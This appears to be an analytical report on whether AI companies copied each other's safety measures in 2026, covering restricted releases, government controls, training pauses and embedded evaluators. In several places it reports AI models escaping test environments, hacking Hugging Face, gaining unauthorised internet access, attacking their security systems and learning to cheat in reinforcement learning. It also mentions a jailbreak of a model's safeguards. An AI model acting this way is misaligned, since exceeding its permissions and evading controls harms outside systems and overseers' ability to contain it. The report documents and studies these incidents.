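OpenAI has since proposed a requirement for training that is close to the "strong argument" in Anthropic's recommendations. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI wanted this documentation to become a safety case, the kind of structured argument that aviation and nuclear companies make, and was working on a framework to make such cases standard practice. But safety cases are much older than either company's policy, and Google already used the term.

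Even a close copy of the Risk Report would be hard to credit to Anthropic's influence, because California and the European Union already require companies to report much of the same information. The case for imitation is somewhat stronger for outside scrutiny. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced that four organisations, including METR, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic had already committed to embedded evaluators, but the White House Accord then recommended similar steps before OpenAI made its announcement.

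OpenAI has also come to share Anthropic's reasoning about acting alone, and both companies now want the strictest rules to apply to everyone at once. In a post described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. It proposed common thresholds that no company would cross without showing that its safeguards work, but did not specify where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass it.

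### Does a retreat spread more easily than a restraint?

There are good reasons to expect laxity to spread more easily than restraint. A company needs engineers and money to copy a safeguard, but it can drop a promise by editing a document. The companies' own rules also favour laxity. The competitor clauses in OpenAI's and Google's rules can allow them to relax a safeguard if just one rival is careless. Unless Anthropic is clearly ahead, it promises to delay only if it has strong evidence that all its leading rivals are careful.

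The dates support this idea less than one might expect. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published a similar one after three months and Google DeepMind after eight. Anthropic broadened its escape clause in October 2024, and OpenAI added allowances for rivals' conduct after six months and Google after eleven. So the loosening spread a little more slowly than the restraint had. In both cases the companies may have drawn on the same earlier source, since METR's 2023 proposal for such policies already included an exception for dangerous rivals.

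Version 3.0 did not set off an obvious collapse in rivals' commitments. Google tightened the wording of its competitor allowances in April 2026. By June, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their promises to pause, but OpenAI and Google had begun loosening their rules in 2025, before version 3.0. xAI had never firmly promised to pause, so it had little to withdraw. OpenAI's later changes, the best documented of any rival's, made its rules stricter, and OpenAI attributed them to an accident of its own.

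Anthropic's retreat could still have had effects that can't be traced by comparing dates. A company considering a firm promise to pause in 2026 might have decided against it after Anthropic withdrew the industry's most prominent example. Lawmakers might also have found it harder to demand such a promise once Anthropic had called it unworkable for a single company.

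## Did rivals copy Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to put it on general sale because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic gave access only to organisations that would use it to secure software. OpenAI also restricted some tools for security work that spring, but it had started two months before Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI did not limit the launch of a whole general-purpose model until June, when the US government asked it to.

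### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning; it was not built for hacking. Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws that software makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in a system known for its security. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start because attackers could use the same ability, and it expected other developers to reach that ability before long.

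Project Glasswing, the programme for sharing the model, began with eleven outside partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. By June about 200 firms had access, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic invited other AI companies to help set standards for the industry, but it did not ask them to withhold their own models.

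Anthropic released a model in the same class to the public on June 9, nine weeks after the announcement. (Amodei's figure of four months presumably includes time before the announcement.) Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two new models were the same system with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers sent requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, along with suspected attempts at distillation (training a competing model on Fable's answers). The classifiers rerouted requests in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which did not have the hacking safeguards.

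The public waited nine weeks for most of the model's capabilities, and Anthropic kept withholding the hacking ability after that. In October, Anthropic replaced Glasswing with three tiers of access that security teams apply for.

The delay's cost to Anthropic is hard to estimate. Glasswing participants who used up their credits would pay two and a half times as much for Mythos Preview as Anthropic later charged for Fable 5. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity. When it launched Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed. It might have struggled to offer the more expensive Mythos Preview to everyone in April even if it had thought that safe.

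### How large the jump was

Rivals had more than publicity to copy only if Mythos Preview was better at hacking than other models, and some sceptics suggested it was not. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, examines the public evidence by combining about fifteen tests of hacking ability into one index and comparing each model with the trend since early 2025. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

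The sceptics had some reason to think the two models were equal. A few early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

Most of the tests measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In April, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record across 21 organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262 percent above. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Their leader saw no evidence that it worked better than the tools they already had.

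Epoch AI still concluded that the danger was more than hype, because wide access to such a model would force software makers to patch much faster. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reached a similar view in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, calling the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

### OpenAI's restricted access

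OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, before Anthropic announced Glasswing, so it cannot have copied the idea from Glasswing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a pilot in which security professionals who verify their identity face fewer refusals, and selected teams can request even more permissive models. OpenAI had been adding safeguards against the use of its models for hacking since 2025, and its own Preparedness Framework covered that risk.

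On April 14, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individual defenders and offered the most trusted of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses less security work. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026), an article in the trade publication SecureWorld, presented this as OpenAI's answer to Mythos. The timing suggests that competition with Anthropic played some part. But OpenAI probably began work on the model before Anthropic's announcement, and giving more people access is weak evidence that it was copying Anthropic's restraint.

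OpenAI also disagreed with Anthropic's approach. It wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads as a criticism of Glasswing's invited list. It preferred to verify people's identities by clear rules and to automate the process over time. It also judged its existing safeguards sufficient for broad release of its current models, and expected versions of those safeguards to be sufficient for more powerful ones.

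OpenAI then acted on that judgement by releasing GPT-5.5 to the public in late April. The following month it gave a limited group access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes as mainly more permissive, and not intended to be much more capable. So Anthropic kept its most capable model from the public, while OpenAI sold its own to everyone and restricted the version with fewer refusals.

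With Fable 5, Anthropic moved to much the same arrangement, selling a guarded model to the public and keeping a less guarded version for vetted users. The tiers it introduced in October are closer to OpenAI's programme than to the original Glasswing. If either company copied the other's access system, Anthropic is more likely to have copied OpenAI, given the dates. But both may have found independently that a hand-picked list cannot serve every hospital and software firm that needs defending.

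### Google, Meta and xAI

The little evidence available suggests that Google and Meta had no comparable model to withhold. On one test of complete simulated attacks that Epoch AI collected, Mythos Preview succeeded 29 percent of the time, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark never succeeded. A single test can't establish how good either company's models were at hacking in general, but a company whose model fails every trial has little reason to restrict it because of its hacking ability. xAI is not known to have limited a release for that reason either.

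The rivals' inaction that spring is weak evidence against the first-mover argument. As far as is known, none of them had a model ready in April that could hack as well as Mythos Preview, so none had to choose between following Anthropic and overtaking it. Even GPT-5.5 was well behind the version of Mythos Preview that the Glasswing partners used.

### The government steps in

From June onwards, a developer's limited release was no longer reliable evidence of what the developer wanted.

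On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework under which the government would examine frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order concentrates on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The order included a clause stating that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

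Ten days later the Commerce Department issued an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that the government's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the jailbreak was used to find a few minor flaws that were already known, and found that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

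That account comes from one side of the dispute, and the other side published little. The government also had some grounds for concern. Anthropic disclosed at launch that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short trial, although outside testers had found none in more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic had also been warning publicly for two months about how dangerous such a model could be.

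Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, MeriTalk reports. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI wrote that it was doing so at the government's request and planned a general release within weeks. In a post quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open one. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI also said such a process should not become the long-term default. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

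| Date in 2026 | Limit | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | OpenAI offers more permissive security tools only to verified users | OpenAI's choice, before Glasswing |
| April 7 | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | Anthropic's choice |
| April 14 | OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders | Extension of OpenAI's own programme |
| May 7 | OpenAI previews GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited group | Extension of OpenAI's own programme |
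| June 9 | Anthropic sells Fable 5 to all but restricts Mythos 5 | Anthropic's choice, in consultation with the government |
| June 12 | Anthropic withdraws both models | Government order |
| June 26 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group | Government request |

Altman's post is unusually good evidence because companies rarely reveal what they would have done without outside pressure. OpenAI had planned an open launch and gave it up for the government. That plan was consistent with Anthropic's example, since Anthropic had put a Mythos-class model on general sale that month. OpenAI's later slowdown of Astra is a separate case because it concerned training as well as release.

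### Could Anthropic still have caused it?

Anthropic may have influenced OpenAI indirectly, through the government. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the executive order to the announcement of Mythos in April. If that is right, Anthropic's warning alarmed officials, who then asked OpenAI to hold back a model. This resembles the route through lawmakers that Amodei has in mind, except that Congress passed no law and Anthropic, which had moved first, was also the first company to lose a product.

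People still dispute how voluntary the system is. Adam Conner, who wrote the think tank's analysis, argues that it amounts to licensing, because OpenAI received its request just after watching the government force a competitor's models off the market. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion. The administration reportedly completed its framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

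A secret framework makes it harder for any company to set a norm by example. If a developer now releases a model to only a few partners, its rivals can't tell whether it saw a danger or the government asked it to limit the release. The events of June also changed what a developer can expect after announcing that its model is dangerous. The warning might bring rivals under the same restrictions, so that caution puts the developer at less of a disadvantage. It might also lead the government to block the developer's next product. Anthropic says it wants the government to have the power to stop unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

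### What had changed since 2019

When OpenAI held back GPT-2, it feared misuse that it had not seen. Anthropic could point to real flaws in software that billions of people use, and outside bodies confirmed much of what it said. That should have made Anthropic's example more persuasive, but following it was also a greater commercial risk. GPT-2 had no paying customers, whereas by 2026 a few weeks without a flagship model could mean losing business to a competitor. Hugging Face and AI21 had named OpenAI as their reason for waiting, with no government involved. No rival is known to have named Anthropic in 2026, and the one that limited a comparable launch gave the government as its reason.

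### How long a restricted release can protect anyone

Anthropic's nine-week delay may not have depended on rivals also waiting. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about four months further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5. If OpenAI needed about four months to close that gap, Anthropic could wait nine weeks without a rival reaching the same level first. The intervals around the two estimates overlap, however, so this is uncertain.

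Over a longer period, the protection from restricting a model's release depends on developers who publish their weights. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had earlier estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

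A lag of six to seven months from April 7 would have ended in October or early November. The lag could be longer for Mythos Preview because the model was seven months ahead of the old trend. If open-weight models improve at that trend's pace and stay six and a half months behind it, they would need thirteen and a half months to match Mythos Preview, until May 2027. If they are catching up, as the AI Security Institute's figures suggest, they would need less time. Restricting a model may also lengthen the lag a little, because competitors without access can't train on its answers.

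When open-weight models do catch up, they may not have the same safeguards. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did not stop it from helping to develop attacks. The model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in SaferAI's tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, a later model, while it completed safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, but users can remove safeguards from downloaded models.

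The extra months from Anthropic's restricted release help only if software makers fix the flaws and users install the fixes. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received the update. For flaws like these, faster updates might protect people more than a few more weeks of restraint by a rival.

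## Did the training slowdowns of 2026 spread?

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed the training of new models twice in the second half of 2026. The leaders of Google DeepMind and xAI said they agreed that the industry should slow down, but there is no public sign that either company, or Meta, held back a training run for safety reasons. Three of the four slowdowns followed security incidents involving the company's own models. The fourth, Anthropic's delay in November, did not, and it is too recent to show whether rivals will copy it.

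Training slowdowns are harder to study than restricted releases, because outsiders can seldom see them and technical problems may explain why a model arrives late. So outsiders depend mostly on what the companies choose to announce.

### OpenAI slows down Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. After the break-in, it immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could safely resume.

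On August 7, after early tests of its next model, Astra, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

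OpenAI gave more detail on August 18, saying it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

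The largest run restarted on August 28. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, Astra did meet the Critical threshold, but its safeguards were now good enough for release. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In another, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none.

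These results are encouraging, but OpenAI decided for itself what result was good enough, less than four weeks after its first warning about Astra.

The slowdown is still the clearest case of a frontier safety framework holding back training. If Anthropic's example helped produce OpenAI's rule, its effect was delayed until August 2026, six months after Anthropic dropped its own pause commitment. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* notes the contrast between the two companies and calls the norm "fragile".

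The framework was not the only reason for the slowdown, however. A company whose agents have just broken out of a test environment needs to repair that environment before running more of them, whatever its policy requires. Holding back the largest run until there was better evidence about the models' behaviour went beyond what the repair required.

### Anthropic's first pause

Anthropic initially did not follow OpenAI's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published the next day, reports Anthropic's view that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause.

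About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training too. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

The dates make it unlikely that Anthropic copied OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning. Anthropic disclosed its own pause in the week of August 31. If that pause had lasted several weeks by then, it probably began before August 18, when OpenAI made its pause public. It could have begun after August 7, when OpenAI said it was slowing Astra, but Anthropic attributed it to its own incidents.

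The companies' other measures also look like similar responses to a similar problem. Both companies traced part of it to reinforcement learning, in which a model may learn to cheat or cause harm if that earns a higher score. Both built systems that can stop a model when it appears to be breaking out of its test environment. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, well before the summer's incidents.

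If Anthropic's pause was under way on August 19, the company was playing down the need for a pause while taking one itself. It may have meant only that its models had not behaved as badly as OpenAI's. A secret pause can't influence rivals until the company discloses it, and by then it is too late for them to pause for all the same weeks.

Some people in the industry credited employees for the pauses. In July, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published *Pacing the Frontier*, the petition for government help in slowing AI. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. After the pauses became public, Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked on X whether they were a success for the petition, and suggested that the companies slow down before an accident next time.

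The letter may have made a pause easier to defend inside both companies, especially since Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed it. But it was itself a response to the incidents. It also called for a mechanism to cover every developer, which neither company's pause provided.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not decisions each company makes as it goes along. He also thought the companies still lacked serious measures to prevent such incidents.

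### Amodei's essay and the endorsements

On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how more dangerous ones might go wrong. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two for research could greatly reduce the danger.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet.

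Amodei's plan has three steps. Developers would admit outside evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and finally governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and he announced no slowdown of Anthropic's own models that day.

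*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that rivals responded to the essay within hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but an hour after the essay appeared he quoted it and wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed early that afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

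The case that Anthropic influenced its rivals is better documented here than for the Responsible Scaling Policy, because all three men named Amodei or his essay. But they could agree with him without giving anything up, because he had asked for limits that would apply to everyone, and no such limits existed yet.

The companies also had other reasons to sound cautious. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned and publicly warned about the technology. Members of Congress wanted to act before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

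Altman did announce one costly decision that day. OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because he thought it could do its safety work better as a private company. But he had already said so in an interview recorded on Friday, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, so the essay is unlikely to have been the reason.

### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI paused training again on September 20, eight days after Altman's endorsement. An internal model had got past security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The pause lasted eleven days and covered the company's most powerful models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the improvements OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient.

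The endorsement may have made it harder for OpenAI to keep going after another escape, but the escape alone is enough to explain why it didn't. The escape also casts doubt on the decision to restart the largest run on August 28. OpenAI had required stronger safeguards before resuming, yet within about three weeks one of its models had got past some of its defences. This supports Adler's complaint that extra time is useful only if companies use it to build controls that work.

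A training pause also leaves most of a company's business untouched. On September 29, during the second pause, OpenAI held its annual conference for software developers and announced products designed to make its AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant. It could keep winning customers with models it had already trained. If rivals gain few customers during a short pause, a developer may find it easier to accept one, but it also gives up less than the word "pause" suggests.

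### The White House Accord

That same day, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA.

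Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control.

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. It also makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
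4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives reports from the auditors.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train its models or specifies when it must stop.

The accord creates no legal obligation. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead and project optimism. The accord does not rule out later laws. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

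Meta's and xAI's signatures are the most informative. Zuckerberg was not among the leaders who endorsed Amodei's essay on September 12, and xAI had the weakest record on safety frameworks of the large American developers. By signing, both companies accepted that outsiders should check their controls. But they signed at a table with the president, so the accord is better evidence of the White House's influence than of the influence of Anthropic's example. The companies also didn't give up any planned training runs by signing.

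### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators spread further than any slowdown did. These are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. In Amodei's plan, they examine the training process as well as finished models, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether its models are aligned. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

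He considers evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. A company that agrees to slow down needs to know that its rivals are doing the same, but it can't see their training runs. An evaluator inside each company could in principle confirm that the company is keeping its promise.

Anthropic committed first, on September 12. Altman called the proposal a "great idea" within days and said OpenAI would follow. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators that autumn, and OpenAI announced its own, including METR, in November.

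This is the best evidence from 2026 that one developer's commitment changed what a rival did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the specific proposal, promised to match it and did so in about two months. The accord came before he fulfilled that promise but after he made it, and its requirement is weaker. An outside auditor could satisfy the accord without having an office in the company or seeing a training run in progress.

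Still, Altman's promise was a smaller change for OpenAI than it suggests. The company had already brought in METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic then announced that it would have METR review its own incidents from that summer. So OpenAI was the first of the two to bring in outside investigators after the summer's accidents, although Anthropic was the first to promise outsiders permanent access.

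The commitment was also easier to copy than a slowdown. Evaluators need staff time and access to secrets, but they don't stop a company from training its next model unless the company acts on what they find. Even so, Google, Meta and xAI have not announced evaluators with employee-like access, though all three signed the accord and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's general direction.

### Anthropic delays its next model

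Anthropic's second slowdown was the only one not forced by an accident. On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company had decided the next generation needed better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

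He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if a rival is only two weeks behind and doesn't slow down, most of the effect on the frontier disappears.

It is hard to judge from outside how much the slowdown hurt Anthropic. Pretraining comes first, so starting it late should delay the finished model, but the company may recover some of the time in later stages. It can also use the idle chips to serve customers, and it was short of computing power earlier in the year. But RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the LessWrong post, points out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices too, including moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to alignment and safety.

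Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei sees this experiment as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

A two-week wait before researchers can use a new model slows their progress only slightly. Suppose a company trains a new model every twelve weeks, and each one lets its researchers work twice as fast as the previous one did. If a week with the old model produces one unit of progress, twelve weeks with the new one produce 24 units. With the wait, the researchers spend two weeks with the old model and ten with the new one, and produce 22 units, about 8 percent less. The wait would matter more if models began to improve each other within days.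 It also gives staff two weeks to notice problems before a new model helps build its successor.

Amodei still regards a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that slowing down by more than America's lead over China would let Chinese projects pull ahead. He says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By his reasoning, the six-week delay uses only a small part of it.

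### OpenAI's response

Altman and Brockman published their own essay later the same day. They proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits would change over time, but Altman and Brockman gave no number for them, named nobody to enforce them and had no agreement with other developers.

OpenAI announced no delay to match Anthropic's. It published its essay only hours after Amodei's and may have been preparing it for some time, so the shared date is weak evidence that either company influenced the other. It is also too early to count OpenAI's inaction as a refusal, since by early December it had known about Anthropic's delay for less than a week. Whether OpenAI starts its next large pretraining run on schedule will be a better test, if outsiders can find out.

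OpenAI has complained that it must decide when to hold back without knowing what standards its rivals apply. Anthropic faces the same difficulty, because its policy depends on the same missing information. Embedded evaluators could help. METR works with both companies and could compare their safeguards, but only if each company lets it share what it learns. The regular meetings promised in the accord could also help if the companies exchange details there and not just general principles.

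Competition law is another obstacle, because it restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He is right about measures a company can take alone, such as repairing its test environments. An agreement between companies to delay training is harder, which may be why the slowdowns of 2026 were all decisions by single companies.

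### Who slowed and who only agreed

| Developer | Public support for slowing | Announced slowdown | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Endorsed the July letter and Amodei's September essay | Reinforcement learning on its newest models | Two weeks, announced in August; largest run on hold until August 28 | Hugging Face incident; signs that Astra was at the Critical level for hacking |
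| OpenAI | | Training of its most powerful models | Eleven days from September 20 | A model gained unauthorised internet access |
| Anthropic | Endorsed the July letter; Amodei's two essays | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Two incidents involving its models |
| Anthropic | | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks from November | Higher standard for security and alignment |
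| Google | Hassabis endorsed the September essay | None | | |
| xAI | Musk endorsed the September essay | None | | |
| Meta | Some employees signed the July letter | None | | |

Accidents explain most of the slowing, but not all of it. Axios reports that every major AI lab, including Meta, had disclosed security incidents by August. If an incident were enough to make a company pause, more of them would have paused. OpenAI's incident was the worst, which may be why the company was the first to announce a pause. But OpenAI and Anthropic were also the two companies that had endorsed their employees' letter. Their leaders already believed that AI might need to slow down, and an accident gave them a reason to act on that belief.

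One company's accident also seems to have influenced another more than its restraint did. Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Anthropic's November delay is consistent with that, and he did not present it as a response to OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI gave its own incidents and test results as its reasons for slowing. Developers train their models by similar methods, so they can learn something about their own systems from a rival's accident, whereas they learn mainly what the rival thinks from a pause.

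This makes the slowdowns weak evidence for a norm, even though two close rivals slowed within weeks of each other. Neither company said it had held back because it expected others to do so. Each acknowledged that slowing down put it at a competitive disadvantage. Nolan thinks each was trying to look more attentive to safety than the other without slowing so much that it lost customers to a better model. Such competition resembles the race to the top, but it encourages companies to pause only long enough to have something to announce.

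### Suspicions about motive

Sacks suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were not serious, and on the night of September 12 he dared them to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an attempt to influence the election.

Both companies also had a lot of money at stake. According to Basu, the leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI postponed its own share sale, but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A reputation for caution could be valuable to either company, particularly after a summer of embarrassing accidents. OpenAI needed it more, since the New York Times reported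 on September 29 that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

The companies answered the suspicion mainly by pointing to what they had given up to be cautious. Altman said OpenAI would not go public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Amodei wrote that Anthropic had kept warning people and asking for regulation even when critics accused it of hype or regulatory capture, and that it had tried to put "prudence over profit". Neither reply rules out a commercial motive, since a company can lose money on a delay now and hope to earn it back later by being trusted more.

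Anthropic did fairly well by Sacks's own test. It delayed a model in November although neither a government order nor an accident forced it to. OpenAI's two pauses were also voluntary, but it had urgent repairs to make, so they are weaker evidence of its willingness to slow down when nothing has gone wrong. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

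## Do Chinese developers adopt safety norms set by Western companies?

Chinese developers have made some of the same safety promises as Western companies but have copied very little of what those companies do. No Chinese developer appears to have delayed a training run in the autumn of 2026 because Anthropic or OpenAI had done so. Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to publish a frontier safety framework, but none of them published one. Chinese developers test their models mostly for what their government requires.

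When American developers say that a rival will build the technology anyway, they often mean China. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI would support a pause only if companies in several countries, including China, agreed to stop at the same time.

### Promises made in Seoul and Beijing

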